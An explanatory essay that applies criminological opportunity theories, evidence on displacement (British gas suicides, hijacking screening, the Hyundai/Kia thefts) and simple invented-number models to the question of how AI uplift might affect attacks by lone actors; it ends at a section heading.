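# What the criminology of opportunity implies about AI uplift to lone attackers

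## What do opportunity theories of crime say?

Opportunity theories of crime trace harmful acts to the situations in which people commit them. Environmental criminologists, who work with these theories, study why a crime happened at a particular address, at a particular hour and by a particular method, whereas criminologists of other schools mostly study offenders and look for the causes of crime in upbringing, poverty or personality. Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) point out in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* that environmental criminology can account for crimes by people who fit no criminal profile.

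The theories grew out of research on crimes such as burglary and car theft, but they also bear on a newer worry that artificial intelligence could help lone actors and small cells carry out attacks. A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without direction from an organisation. A small cell is a handful of people who plan an attack together, also without such direction. These people already have a motive but no trainers or specialists to call on, and AI may supply some of the capability they lack. Researchers use the term uplift for how much more a person can achieve with AI than with other available means, such as a search engine or a library. How much harm uplift would cause depends on whether a lack of capability was holding these people back.

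### A rise in crime that hardship could not explain

In 1979 the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published a paper on why crime in the United States had risen steeply since 1947, even though many of the conditions people usually blamed for crime had improved. Incomes were up, more young people finished school, and fewer families were poor. Anyone who thought hardship caused crime should have expected crime to fall.

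Their answer was routine activity theory. They argued that a crime can happen only when a likely offender meets a suitable target at a place and time where no capable guardian is present. People's ordinary routines (when they leave for work, what they own, who stays at home) determine how often these conditions coincide. So crime can rise without any growth in the number of people inclined to steal or attack, if there is more worth taking or if fewer people are around to watch it.

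Felson and Clarke (1998), in *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, a report for the British Home Office, describe how transistors and plastics filled the homes of the 1960s with durable goods light enough to carry away. Over the postwar decades, more women also took full-time jobs, so more homes stood empty in the daytime. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set sold that year. This correlation is weak evidence by itself that lighter goods led to more burglary, because anything else that changed steadily over those decades would also have tracked the burglary rate. The explanation gains some support from thieves' choices within any one year, since they take small electronics more often than heavy goods, unless the heavy goods have wheels or a motor.

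Felson and Clarke write of targets rather than victims because the victim is often elsewhere when, for example, a television is stolen from the house. A target can be a person or an object, and its risk depends on how much the offender values it, how easily he can move it, whether he can see it and whether he can get to it. The guardian can be a neighbour or a co-worker, and is seldom a police officer. Most guardians don't know they are guarding anything. *The Where, When and How of Crime*, a textbook chapter by Townsley, gives the example of a student working in a quiet park who leaves a laptop unattended for a few minutes to buy a drink. A thief who would take the laptop then would probably walk on if a friend were sitting with it.

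### Guardians, handlers and place managers

Cohen and Felson took the offender as given. Later versions of the theory included people who restrain potential offenders. Felson recounts in *Those Who Discourage Crime* that he added one such person, the "handler", in 1986. He took the idea from control theory, Travis Hirschi's account of how social bonds keep people law-abiding. Upbringing first gives a child a "handle", chiefly through attachment to the parents. Someone who knows the child, or can at least find out the child's name, must then be near enough to use it. A teenager who drives to a part of town where nobody recognises him has no handler there, however strong his bonds at home.

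John Eck, who studied the geography of illegal drug markets, added the place manager to the theory in 1994. Place managers are people who control or monitor a setting, such as doormen, bus drivers, receptionists and owners who live in their buildings. Guardians watch targets, handlers watch offenders and managers watch places, and a person who wants to commit a crime must avoid all three.

Felson expects people to act most readily to protect what is their own, then what their employer has told them to look after, then what belongs to the employer but is somebody else's job. He expects least of passing strangers. Criminologists disagree about passers-by. Jane Jacobs and Oscar Newman, who wrote about city streets and housing estates, relied heavily on them to keep watch, whereas Pat Mayhew found that when too many people are nearby, each one leaves it to the others. David Weisburd has answered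 that bystanders in Israel do take responsibility for preventing crime, so this may vary between societies.

Handlers may matter more for an attack that one person prepares alone than for theft. Much of the preparation happens far from any guardian at the target, but a parent or flatmate may be nearby throughout.

### How offenders choose

In the 1980s, Derek Cornish and Ronald Clarke developed the rational choice perspective, which explains the same events from the offender's side. They assumed that people commit crimes to get something, but offenders are rational only in a limited sense. Felson and Clarke describe them as considering a few benefits and risks at a time, in a hurry and with poor information. Offenders give more weight to immediate consequences than to later ones, so the chance that somebody will step in on the spot matters more to them than a prison sentence two years away.

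The choices are also specific to each crime, and they can differ within a single legal category. Car theft is the standard example. A joyrider wants good acceleration. Someone stripping cars for parts may prefer an older model, and a thief who plans to resell the car will look for a luxury model, but not one so exotic that the police notice it. Someone who has missed the last bus takes whatever car is handiest. A measure that stops one of these thieves may not stop the others, which is why researchers in this tradition have driven burglars around neighbourhoods and asked them why they would choose a particular street or house.

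Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, divide offending into two stages. In the involvement stage, a person who wants something ordinary, such as money or excitement, comes to see crime as an acceptable way to get it. They describe him as "ready" at the end of this stage. In the event stage, he makes practical decisions about target, timing, method and escape. Nearly all of their advice on prevention concerns the event stage.

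### The five headings of situational prevention

That advice is known as situational crime prevention: reducing crime by changing the settings in which it happens, so that it takes more effort, carries more risk or pays less. Clarke kept a running classification of the techniques. In 1997 it had sixteen entries under four headings, and in 2003 he and Cornish enlarged it to twenty-five under five. Police officers in Britain still meet the same five in the College of Policing's *What is situational crime prevention?*. The everyday examples here come from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*:

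- Increase the effort. A steering column lock makes a car harder to drive away.
- Increase the risks. A family going out for the evening leaves signs that somebody is at home.
- Reduce the rewards. A driver parks off the street, where a passing thief will not see the car.
- Reduce provocations. A busy venue keeps its queues moving and its staff polite, and fewer customers lose their tempers.
- Remove excuses. A landlord writes the rules into the rental agreement, so that no tenant can plead ignorance.

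It was unclear from the start of the programme whether opportunity causes crime or only affects when and where determined people offend. If it is a cause, removing opportunities should reduce crime. Otherwise, removing them should only move crime to another time or place, which criminologists call displacement. Clarke has written that *Crime as Opportunity*, an early Home Office study, did not try to resolve the question, and that he and Felson felt able to call opportunity a cause only twenty-two years later. By then they could cite evaluations that had usually found little displacement and had never found it to be complete.

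### What the theories leave out on purpose

Opportunity theories deliberately leave out why anybody wants to commit a crime. In *Deviant Machines*, a paper that applies criminology to misbehaving AI agents, Lemieux and Abouzeid (2026) observe that routine activity theory "brackets motivation by design", and that Felson kept the word "likely" over "motivated" for that reason. Many textbooks, including Townsley's chapter, still write "motivated offender". Felson and Clarke defend the omission on practical grounds. They saw no immediate prospect of settling the disputes over what makes some people more prone to crime than others, whereas a shop can quickly reduce opportunities for theft by rearranging its shelves.

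Critics have long objected that reducing opportunities for crime treats symptoms and neglects root causes. Felson and Clarke replied that opportunity has as good a claim as anything to be a root cause, because crime always requires a physical opportunity but no particular background. They noted that many people from broken homes never commit a crime and some people from comfortable homes do. Their argument shows that opportunity is a cause of crime, but not that it is the most important one, since by Cohen and Felson's own account a crime also needs a likely offender.

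Richard Wortley, a psychologist who had studied prisons, raised a more awkward objection from inside the field. In a series of papers beginning in 1996, he argued that settings can create the motive for a crime as well as the chance to commit it. A setting can prompt people to offend, pressure them into it, weaken their scruples or provoke them. For example, an office worker who falsifies the accounts because his boss told him to was not looking for an opportunity. In Wortley's model, the situation first readies the person to offend, and the person weighs the pros and cons only afterwards.

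Cornish and Clarke adopted most of Wortley's techniques, and the heading on provocations dates from this exchange, but they conceded much less on the theory. They compared their model to a computer program with default settings, in which the default offender is a predator who has already decided to offend. The settings can be changed to describe someone with scruples, who needs an excuse, or someone who offends only when provoked, but they thought these were special cases. One opportunity may be enough for a person who is ready to offend, but people who aren't ready rarely turn to crime over a single irritation, unless it threatens their lives. Surroundings usually create a motive from nothing only when people live in them for a long time with little hope of escape, as prisoners do.

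This argument rests mostly on the logic of the model. Cornish and Clarke admitted that they could not estimate how many offenders fall outside the default or how much crime they commit, and that their perspective explains little about how motives form. That may not matter much for burglary, but it matters more for political or ideological violence, where the motive can take months to develop. Somebody who spends those months in a community that praises attackers looks more like Wortley's prisoner than like a thief passing an open window, even though he could in principle leave.

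Cornish and Clarke also assumed that the default offender has enough knowledge, skill and experience to keep the risks low and the takings high, because they wanted to stop people who were already succeeding. Critics have paid less attention to this assumption, which means that the model holds ability constant as well as motive. That simplification is fair for crimes such as burglary, since a great many people can force a window, but poor for an attack that takes rare skill, where AI might change the offender's ability. Paul Ekblom and Nick Tilley had already tried to fix this problem in 2000 by adding a "resourceful offender" to the theory.

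## What does it mean to say that capability, motivation or opportunity binds?

Routine activity theory originally combined ability with motivation. In Cohen and Felson's 1979 paper, the likely offender had both an inclination to commit crime and the ability to act on it. Ekblom and Tilley (2000) separated the two in *Going equipped*. They argued that offenders can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the necessary resources. Explaining a pattern of crime therefore also requires asking what resources offenders have, who has them and how technology changes them.

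An opportunity is a relation between a person and a target. A locked bicycle is an opportunity for a thief with a cordless angle grinder, but not for one with bare hands. In *Group test*, a trial of bicycle locks, Kesteven reports that these widely sold tools cut through most locks in seconds, and blames them for a recent rise in the risk of theft. The risk can rise in this way even if the bicycles, the locks and the number of people who want to steal stay the same. Lock makers have since brought out grinder-resistant designs, which take the opportunity away again.

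Inclination matters in the same way. *A Micro Theory of Crime Opportunities* gives the example of an open, unguarded cash register, which a law-abiding customer sees as a problem to mention to the clerk.

Ekblom had been developing a fuller framework since the early 1990s. The version in his *Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity* (2008) divides the immediate causes of a crime into eleven categories. It separates a person's long-term predisposition to offend, their short-term readiness (debts, drink, a recent argument) and their resources for committing crime, such as skills, inside knowledge, tools and trusted collaborators. Ekblom also counts the ability to overcome moral inhibitions as a resource, though most people would call it motivation, so his categories don't completely separate capability from motivation. The framework includes "crime promoters", who supply tools or information, sometimes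 without realising it. Roach, Ekblom and Flynn adapted the framework to terrorism in *Conjunction of Terrorist Opportunity* (2005).

If opportunity depends on an attacker's resources, every gain in capability is also a gain in opportunity, and asking which one holds attackers back makes no sense. We can separate them by where a change happens. Capability is what a person brings to an attack, and opportunity is what the surroundings offer. For a bicycle thief, a better grinder adds capability and a weaker lock adds opportunity, even if the result is the same theft. Advice from an AI system comes from outside the attacker, but it counts as capability because he ends up with knowledge he didn't have.

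### A theft that anyone could learn

A wave of car thefts in the United States comes close to a natural experiment on know-how. For years Hyundai and Kia sold many models there without an immobiliser, a device that stops the engine from starting unless the right key is nearby. Immobilisers were standard on 26% of the two makers' 2015 model lines, against 96% for all other makers, according to the Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025). Yet before 2020, owners of Hyundais and Kias made theft claims at about the national average rate, apparently because few thieves knew about the weakness.

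Then teenagers in Milwaukee began filming themselves stealing these cars with ordinary household items, and in June 2022 the videos went viral. Rollins (2024), in *Information Spread through Social Media and Engagement in Crime*, compared thefts of the two makes with thefts of other cars in 60 large cities, leaving out Milwaukee and two others where the method had already spread locally. Over the next fifteen months, thefts of Hyundais and Kias in the average city rose from about 10 a month to about 75, relative to other makes. The rise was steeper in cities with more Facebook ties to Milwaukee, which makes it more likely that the videos caused it. Thieves don't seem to have switched from other crimes, since in those cities thefts of other makes rose slightly more than elsewhere and no other major type of crime fell.

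The videos showed people how to steal these cars, but they also raised the reward, because a teenager who filmed his own theft could win attention for it. So we can't conclude that capability was the binding constraint. In the well-connected cities, arrests for car theft rose by about a third among people aged 18 to 25 and not at all among those aged 31 to 35, even though the median age at arrest had been 31 before the videos spread. Rollins takes this as a sign that attention was the main incentive, but could not separate this effect from younger people's greater use of social media.

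The aftermath is a little more informative. In February 2023 the makers began offering a software upgrade that stops the car from starting without its key. The Highway Loss Data Institute found 46% fewer theft claims for upgraded cars than for cars without the upgrade, but 50% more vandalism claims, possibly because thieves broke in and then couldn't drive away. If so, plenty of people were still willing to steal the cars but no longer could. However, claims also fell during 2024 for cars without the upgrade. In IIHS's *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024), Matt Moore of the institute had predicted a gradual decline, partly because thieves would learn that the cars were harder to steal (opportunity) and partly because the fad would get stale (motivation).

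### Two ways to combine the factors

Every attack requires someone who is willing and able to carry it out and whom nobody stops. Knowing this is not enough to work out how the number of attacks depends on how common each of these three conditions is.

In a weakest-link model, only the scarcest factor matters, and more of anything else changes nothing. In a product model, the factors multiply:

attacks = people × share willing × share able × share not stopped

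The weakest-link model and the product model can give very different answers from the same numbers. Imagine a million people who share a grievance (all the figures here are invented to keep the arithmetic easy). In a given year, 1 in 1,000 of them is willing to attack (1,000 people), 1 in 20 would be able to (50,000), and half would get past the police and everyone else who might stop them (500,000). The weakest-link model takes the smallest of these groups, which gives 1,000 attacks. The product model multiplies the population by all three fractions, 1,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/20 × 1/2, which gives 25.

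| Change (invented numbers) | Attacks, weakest-link model | Attacks, product model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 25 |
| Twice as many people are willing | 2,000 | 50 |
| Twice as many people are able | 1,000 | 50 |
| Twice as many people get through | 1,000 | 50 |

If the product model is closer to the truth than the weakest-link model, doubling the number of people able to attack doubles the number of attacks, however few people are willing. It would then be a mistake to argue from the weakest-link model that AI help with skills is harmless here because willing people are scarce.

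But the product model makes it harder to say what "binding" means. Doubling any factor has the same effect, so we can't tell which one to worry about from how scarce it is. We also need to know how far each factor could move. The binding constraint is therefore best defined as the factor that would most increase the number or severity of attacks if it rose by a realistic amount.

Suppose a new tool could raise the able share from 5% to 20%, a year of intense propaganda could raise the number of willing people from 1,000 to 1,400, and cuts to policing could raise the share who get through from 50% to 60%. The first change alone would raise the yearly total from 25 to 100, the second alone to 35, and the third alone to 30. Capability is therefore the binding constraint in this example, even though able people outnumber willing ones by fifty to one.

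The share of willing people who are able to attack can't exceed 100%, which limits how far better tools can increase the number of attacks. Tools can multiply that number by at most 20 if 5% are able now, and by at most 1.25 if 80% are, though they might still make each attack more harmful. The factor with the most room to rise may not be the one with the most room to fall, so the binding constraint isn't automatically the best place to put a safeguard.

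### Where the simple product goes wrong

Multiplying the shares together assumes that willing people are as likely to be able as everyone else, which may well be wrong. People with rare technical skills often have careers to lose, and if only 1% of the willing were able, the example would produce 5 attacks a year instead of 25. If the grievance were common among engineers and 20% of the willing were able, it would produce 100. If every willing person were able and nobody stopped any of them, the total would be 1,000, the same as in the weakest-link model. The weakest-link model therefore gives the most attacks that the three groups could produce if they overlapped completely.

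This correlation also affects how much harm uplift can do. Advice adds no attacks by making peaceful people more able, but it adds many if the people willing to attack are mostly unskilled and they use it. Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, therefore consider how ready malicious actors are to adopt the technology as well as how it is changing.

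Less able offenders may also be more likely to get caught. Criminologists cautioned that the role of teenagers in the car thefts might look bigger than it was, because inexperienced thieves are caught more often (Fortune, 2023). If people with borrowed know-how are generally easier to stop, doubling the number of able people would less than double the number of successful attacks. The car thefts offer little support for this. If the newcomers were especially easy to catch, arrests should have risen faster than thefts, but in Rollins's well-connected cities thefts rose by 22% and arrests by only 16%. However, the arrest figures are noisy, and the police may have been overstretched.

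A second complication is that motivation responds to capability. People decide whether to try something partly by how hard it looks. Suppose the tool that raises the able share to 20% also makes the attack look easy enough that 1,500 people are willing instead of 1,000. The number of attacks then rises from 25 to 150, rather than to 100. The extra 50 attacks come from people who would not have been willing without the tool, but the tool still caused them, so an estimate of uplift that holds willingness fixed will be too low.

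Effort, risk and reward are partly interchangeable, according to Ekblom and Hirschfield's *Developing an alternative formulation of SCP principles* (2014), which grew out of a project to help security managers spot people scouting a site for an attack. If an attack takes more effort, a determined person may accept more risk, as long as the reward is large enough. A measure aimed at one factor can therefore change another.

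Willingness is also a matter of degree. More people would spend a month on a plot than would spend a year, so if AI cuts the work from a year to a month, the number of willing people rises even if nobody becomes angrier. A risk model from the research organisation GovAI represents this with a perseverance rate, the share of people who begin a plot and are willing to work on it for at least a given time.

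Finally, what limits lone attackers can differ by type of attack, so it makes little sense to ask about it without saying which attacks are meant. With the same 1,000 willing people and the same even chance of being stopped, a simple attack that 80% of them could carry out happens 400 times a year, and perfect instruction for everyone would raise that to 500. A difficult attack that only 1 in 10,000 could carry out happens about once in twenty years, and help that made ten times as many people able to do it would raise that to once in two years. That is less than half an extra attack a year, compared with 100 extra simple ones. But if each difficult attack killed a thousand times as many people as a simple one, difficult attacks would account for most of the additional deaths.

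### Telling the three hypotheses apart

If capability binds, plots should mostly fail for technical reasons while the plotters are still trying. Attacks should increase soon after know-how spreads, and people with relevant training should be overrepresented among those who succeed. The car thefts fit the prediction about know-how, but a method that spread without glamour would be a better test. It would count against the hypothesis if a workable method had been public for years and hardly anyone had used it, unless something else, such as a scarce material, had prevented its use.

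If opportunity binds, even skilled and determined people should fail, either at the target or when they try to get materials. The number of attacks should fall when barriers go up or sellers start checking their customers, with no matching rise elsewhere.

If motivation binds, there should be many people who could attack and don't. Attacks should rise and fall with propaganda, political events and publicity for earlier attacks, even when skills and targets stay the same. Many plotters should also give up before they meet any serious obstacle. Motivation is the hardest of the three to check, because someone who loses interest after a week leaves no court record, whereas someone who builds a faulty device often does. Collections of known plots will therefore tend to make motivation look less important than it is. It helps to start instead with everyone who has a relevant skill and count how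 many ever misuse it.

The most ambiguous cases are people who give up at a difficult step. They lacked both the skill to get past it and the will to keep trying until they had learned. What similar people do when they get help with that step shows which mattered more. If they go on to finish, the missing skill was the obstacle, but if they drop out at the next inconvenience, it probably wasn't.

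## When an act is made harder, do people give up or switch to another method?

Governments and companies often make an act harder, which lets researchers count how many people give up and how many switch to another method. Felson and Clarke relied on such counts when they called opportunity a cause of crime. One of the clearest cases concerns suicide.

### The British gas supply

Until the 1960s, most British homes burned gas made from coal. This gas contained carbon monoxide and was the leading means of suicide in the country. In 1958, suppliers introduced natural gas, which contains almost no carbon monoxide, and by 1971 it made up 69% of the gas people used, according to the Harvard School of Public Health's *Means Reduction Saves Lives*. The industry switched because it wanted cheaper gas, so the timing had nothing to do with how many people were suicidal.

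*British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications* (Clarke and Mayhew, 1988) reports that yearly suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries. Gas accounted for 40% of the deaths in 1963 and almost none in 1975. *Controlling Crime Facilitators*, by the suicide researcher David Lester, also gives Clarke and Mayhew's counts for an earlier and a later year. The 1963 split between gas and other methods below is calculated from the 40% share.

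| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | about 2,290 | about 3,430 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | almost none | about 3,690 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

The share of gas suicides that other methods seem to have replaced depends on the years compared. Between 1963 and 1975, suicides by other methods rose by about 260, enough to replace a little over a tenth of the gas suicides that disappeared. Between 1958 and 1977 they rose by 1,275, enough to replace nearly half. But switching can't explain most of that larger rise. From 1958 to 1963, suicides by other methods rose by about 770 while gas suicides fell by only about 350. After 1975, suicides by other methods rose by another 240 or so, when hardly any gas suicides were left to replace. The true share was probably well below half, though it could be more than a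 tenth if something else was reducing suicides by other methods in the same years.

The extent of switching also varied from group to group. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story. United Kingdom suicide rates, 1960-71*, found that gas suicides fell among men and women of every age, in step with the carbon monoxide content of the gas, but that suicides by other methods generally rose, in some groups markedly. Gunnell, Middleton and Frankel, in *Method Availability and the Prevention of Suicide*, traced the offsetting rise among women and younger men to one other method.

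Scotland and the Netherlands also detoxified their gas, yet their overall suicide rates did not fall. Clarke and Mayhew (1989) concluded in *Crime as Opportunity* that suicides by other methods had been rising there anyway, which hid the benefit. That explanation could be used to dismiss almost any contrary result, so it needs checking country by country. Lester and his colleagues did this and found signs of switching in the Netherlands but none in Scotland or Northern Ireland. In the United States, men may have switched to other methods, but women apparently did not.

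Clarke and Mayhew argued that if removing an easy method can stop people with a motive as strong as that for suicide, it should stop thieves too. In their account, a person chooses suicide when moral restraints are weak and a method is at hand that is neither too difficult nor too repugnant. A strong wish to act didn't make every method acceptable. But gas was piped into the home and took no preparation, so the case is mostly evidence about people who lost an easy option, and weaker evidence about people who were ready to work for a hard one.

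### Burglars and other ordinary offenders

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, which contained 574 tests for side effects. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests and the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the protected targets, in 27%. Criminologists call such a fall diffusion of benefits and attribute it partly to offenders' poor information. A burglar who hears that an estate has new locks may not know which streets have them.

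These percentages are shares of tests, not of crimes. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, two reviewers recorded any evidence "consistent with" either effect, which is a low standard, and the numbers are best treated as a general guide. Thirteen of the evaluations had enough data to compare amounts. Where crime moved to nearby places, less moved, on average, than the project had prevented.

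Later reviews had similar findings. In 2011 Kate Bowers and colleagues found that police operations aimed at particular places were at least as likely to spread benefits as to displace crime. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 quasi-experiments in areas larger than a single crime hot spot, also found that displacement was uncommon.

Complete displacement is rare, at least of the kind evaluators usually look for. Most evaluations compared a protected area with the streets around it over a fairly short period. Only 14% of the tests in Guerette and Bowers's review looked for a switch to another type of target, and only about 5% of the studies looked for a switch to another time. A burglar who took up fraud or drove to the next town would usually have gone unnoticed. When Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars in the 1980s, 43% said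 they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took a failure as a sign of bad luck and gave up for the day.

For lone attackers, a change of method matters more than a change of street, and these reviews have the least to offer on it.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Aircraft hijacking is a better comparison, because some hijackers had political aims and researchers have counted other kinds of attack over the same years. The number of hijackings or attempts on flights from American airports fell from 39 in 1969 to two in 1973. At the start of 1973, the United States put metal detectors in its airports and police at the boarding checkpoints, and signed an agreement with Cuba that each country would return or prosecute hijackers.

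The economist William Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* (1978), estimated that there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 without compulsory screening and the higher risk of arrest. Only 11 took place. His estimate assumes that the conditions of 1972 would have continued, but hijacking was partly a craze, which could have faded anyway. Robert Holden later calculated that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States had prompted two more attempts on average, while failed ones had prompted none. If he was right, screening could also have prevented attempts by people who never encountered it, because there were fewer successes to copy.

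Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, asked whether terrorists reacted to these measures as other hijackers did. They modelled the number of days from one hijacking or attempt to the next, using 826 cases worldwide between 1947 and 1985. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of new attempts fell by about 63% among hijackers without terrorist aims, many of whom wanted a ransom or a flight to Cuba. It fell by about 47% among terrorists, but that drop was not statistically significant.

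Dugan and colleagues concluded that the measures had reduced hijackings by other people but not by terrorists. Their data are too weak to prove that nothing stops an ideologue. The study had only 123 terrorist cases, and a 95% confidence interval around the estimate for them runs from a fall of about three quarters to a rise of about a sixth. The difference between the two kinds of hijacker was also well within the range of chance, as Dugan and colleagues noted.

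They could not separate the effects of the three measures either, since all three began within about a month of each other. Tighter screening rules a year earlier had not reduced hijackings of American flights, possibly because would-be hijackers were less likely to notice a change in the rules than a metal detector.

### Where the hijackers went

We can't learn from hijacking counts alone whether people who stopped hijacking did something else instead. In *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, Enders and Sandler (1993) jointly modelled quarterly counts of several kinds of transnational attack from 1968 to 1988 to see whether one kind rose when a policy reduced another. Metal detectors reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, hostage sieges and assassinations increased. When the United States fortified its embassies, sieges became rarer, but assassinations became more common in the long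 run.

The switch from hijacking to kidnapping made sense for the groups involved. A kidnapping, like a hijacking, can bring a ransom, the release of prisoners and heavy press coverage, as *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) explains. But the switch was worse for the victims, since kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Similarly, guards and walls at embassies reduced attacks on the grounds but led to more attacks on diplomats outside them. Sandler told the NSF, the American science funding agency, that a shift from facilities to people may have meant fewer incidents but greater harm to people.

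In 2006 Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley pooled five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime prevention practices, summarises their result as about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. Together, these effects produced no significant change in the number of attacks.

The evidence for this apparently complete displacement, which evaluators of ordinary crime prevention hardly ever find, is weaker than it seems. Four of the five studies used data from between 1968 and 1988, so they are close to being one experiment analysed several times. Kidnappings and assassinations may have been increasing for other reasons, as other suicides were in Britain. Public Safety Canada's summary of the same review describes an almost complete absence of high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism.

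By contrast, Perry and colleagues found little if any displacement after Israel built its West Bank barrier. Suicide bombings, other attacks and deaths all fell, though in some places attackers switched to more opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. Perry and colleagues attribute the fall to the barrier rather than to outside events, but this is difficult to establish because the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising of those years, was also winding down. Two of Perry's co-authors, Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman, had also spent years arguing that such measures work.

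### Does a determined attacker always find a way?

Even a terrorist who expects to die in his attack wants it to work, so a barrier that makes failure likely gives him a reason to drop the plan. The usual objection is that a terrorist, unlike a burglar, won't give up. *Deterring Terrorism* (Trager and Zagorcheva, 2006) lists the standard reasons for thinking that terrorists can't be deterred, though it rejects that conclusion: they are irrational, they care too much about their cause to fear any penalty, and they have no address at which to retaliate. These are mostly reasons why threats of punishment fail, not reasons why barriers would.

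Clarke and Newman made the fullest reply from within criminology to the objection that attackers will switch to another method. In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), they argued that governments should pay much more attention to reducing opportunities by protecting vulnerable targets, controlling tools and weapons, and changing the everyday conditions that make attacks possible. In *Situational Crime Prevention and the Control of Terrorism* (2007), they argued that terrorism is not fundamentally different from crime, in that terrorists also make reasoned choices and each form of attack depends on its own set of opportunities. They summarize the features of an attractive weapon with the acronym MURDEROUS. Their guide for police chiefs, which the Justice Department's COPS Office published, dismisses the objection in a chapter called "Don't Be Diverted by the Displacement Doomsters".

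The assumption that attackers make reasoned choices supports both sides, though. Enders, in the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, starts from it and predicts substitution. He compares terrorist groups to firms that economise on scarce resources, and says they move to a similar type of attack when one type takes more of them. An attacker who weighs his options will abandon a plan that has become too hard, then weigh the options that are left. Whether he switches depends on whether a close substitute exists and whether he can carry it out, so deciding whether terrorists are rational doesn't settle the dispute.

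"Always finds a way" therefore combines two claims: that attackers keep looking for another method, and that they find one as good. There is good evidence that some attackers keep looking, at least among organised groups. But many of the people in the cases above did not find an equally good method. For example, a hijacker who wanted to go to Cuba could not get there by kidnapping a businessman.

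The objection is stronger over longer periods. Hijackings rose again between 1978 and 1981, after hijackers had found ways around the detectors, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler conclude that governments have to keep updating their defences. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2018), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed ten years of research and found much support for situational crime prevention. They called for more research on how displacement differs from adaptation, the slower process by which attackers learn to beat a measure. A study that ends two years after a barrier goes up will miss most adaptation.

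### Better and worse substitutes

Whether prevention is worth it when some people switch depends on how many switch and on what they switch to:

harm avoided per blocked attack = harm of the blocked attack − (share who switch × harm of the substitute)

Suppose that a blocked attack would have killed 10 people and that half of the blocked attackers switch to another method (the figures are invented). If the substitute attack also kills 10, the barrier saves 5 lives on average for each attack it blocks. If the substitute kills 2, the barrier saves 9, but if the substitute kills 30, 5 more people die on average than if the barrier hadn't existed. Even if everyone switches, the barrier saves lives as long as the substitute kills fewer people. The British gas figures cover only deaths, so they can't be used to distinguish people who gave up from people who switched to a less deadly method and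 survived.

Attackers are most likely to switch to an equally or more harmful method when it serves the same purpose and requires no skill or equipment they lack. Kidnapping met both conditions for groups that had been hijacking planes. The risk of such a switch is greater when a barrier protects a place but leaves the people who use it exposed, as with the diplomats.

An attacker who switches methods is likely to do less harm when the blocked method was unusually destructive and the next-best option is much simpler. Harvard's researchers give the example of Sri Lanka, where suicides fell dramatically after the country restricted its more lethal pesticides. Such a measure can save lives even when people switch methods, because some of them will survive. The opportunistic attacks near the West Bank barrier may be another example of a switch to a less harmful method.

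People are most likely to give up when no other method would get them what they wanted, or when they had chosen the method because it was easy. A refusal by one AI model therefore achieves little if an open-weight model, which anyone can download, gives equally good advice. Similarly, controls on a material are most effective when it has no substitute.

### From burglary and suicide to planned killing

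The evidence on burglary applies least well to lone attackers. A burglar who gives up loses an evening, and there will be other houses. An attacker who has spent months on a plan, and has perhaps come to see himself as a soldier, loses much more by stopping. He also has time to look for another method, which a burglar at a locked window does not.

The gas case is more relevant to lone attackers, because it too involved a strong motive and an irreversible act. Like a suicidal person, a would-be killer may find some methods too difficult or too repugnant, however much he wants the result. But a suicidal crisis can pass before another method is available, whereas someone still plotting an attack after six months has shown that his motive lasts. Barriers should therefore deter a larger share of would-be attackers early in their plots, when many are only half committed, than later.

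Lester reviewed a series of studies of guns and homicide. In American regions where more people owned guns, more people were shot dead, but killings by other means were not significantly rarer, as they should have been if people without guns had simply killed in other ways. He found a similar pattern across 20 countries. These simple correlations don't account for other differences between places, and states with stricter handgun laws did not have significantly fewer homicides. Many homicides also begin as quarrels, in which the outcome depends a good deal on what is within reach, unlike in a planned attack.

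The hijacking studies come closest in motive, but the substitution that Enders and Sandler measured was mostly by organisations. A group with money, several trained members and experience of more than one tactic can switch when one tactic fails. A lone actor usually knows few methods and has nobody to ask. Blocking his preferred method is more likely to leave him with something cruder, or with nothing, unless he finds an adviser who knows the alternatives.

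The rarity of mass killings also limits what statistics can show, however good the research. Researchers could measure the effect of detoxified gas because thousands of people died by suicide each year. Suppose instead that a country suffers one planned mass killing a year and a new measure halves the rate. There would be about ten attacks in the decade before the change and five in the decade after, but a gap at least that wide would appear about three times in ten even if the measure had no effect. For attacks this rare, the more useful evidence is what individual plotters did when they could not get a material or master a skill.

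## What limits simple attacks by lone actors?

Most adults could attack someone with a kitchen knife or a car, and very few ever do. The obvious explanation is that hardly anyone wants to, but it is also possible that families and the police stop most of the people who try, or that even a simple attack takes more planning and nerve than it seems to. A simple attack here is one that needs no specialist skill and no weapon the attacker has to build. Where guns are easy to get, that includes most shootings.

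### The main collections of cases

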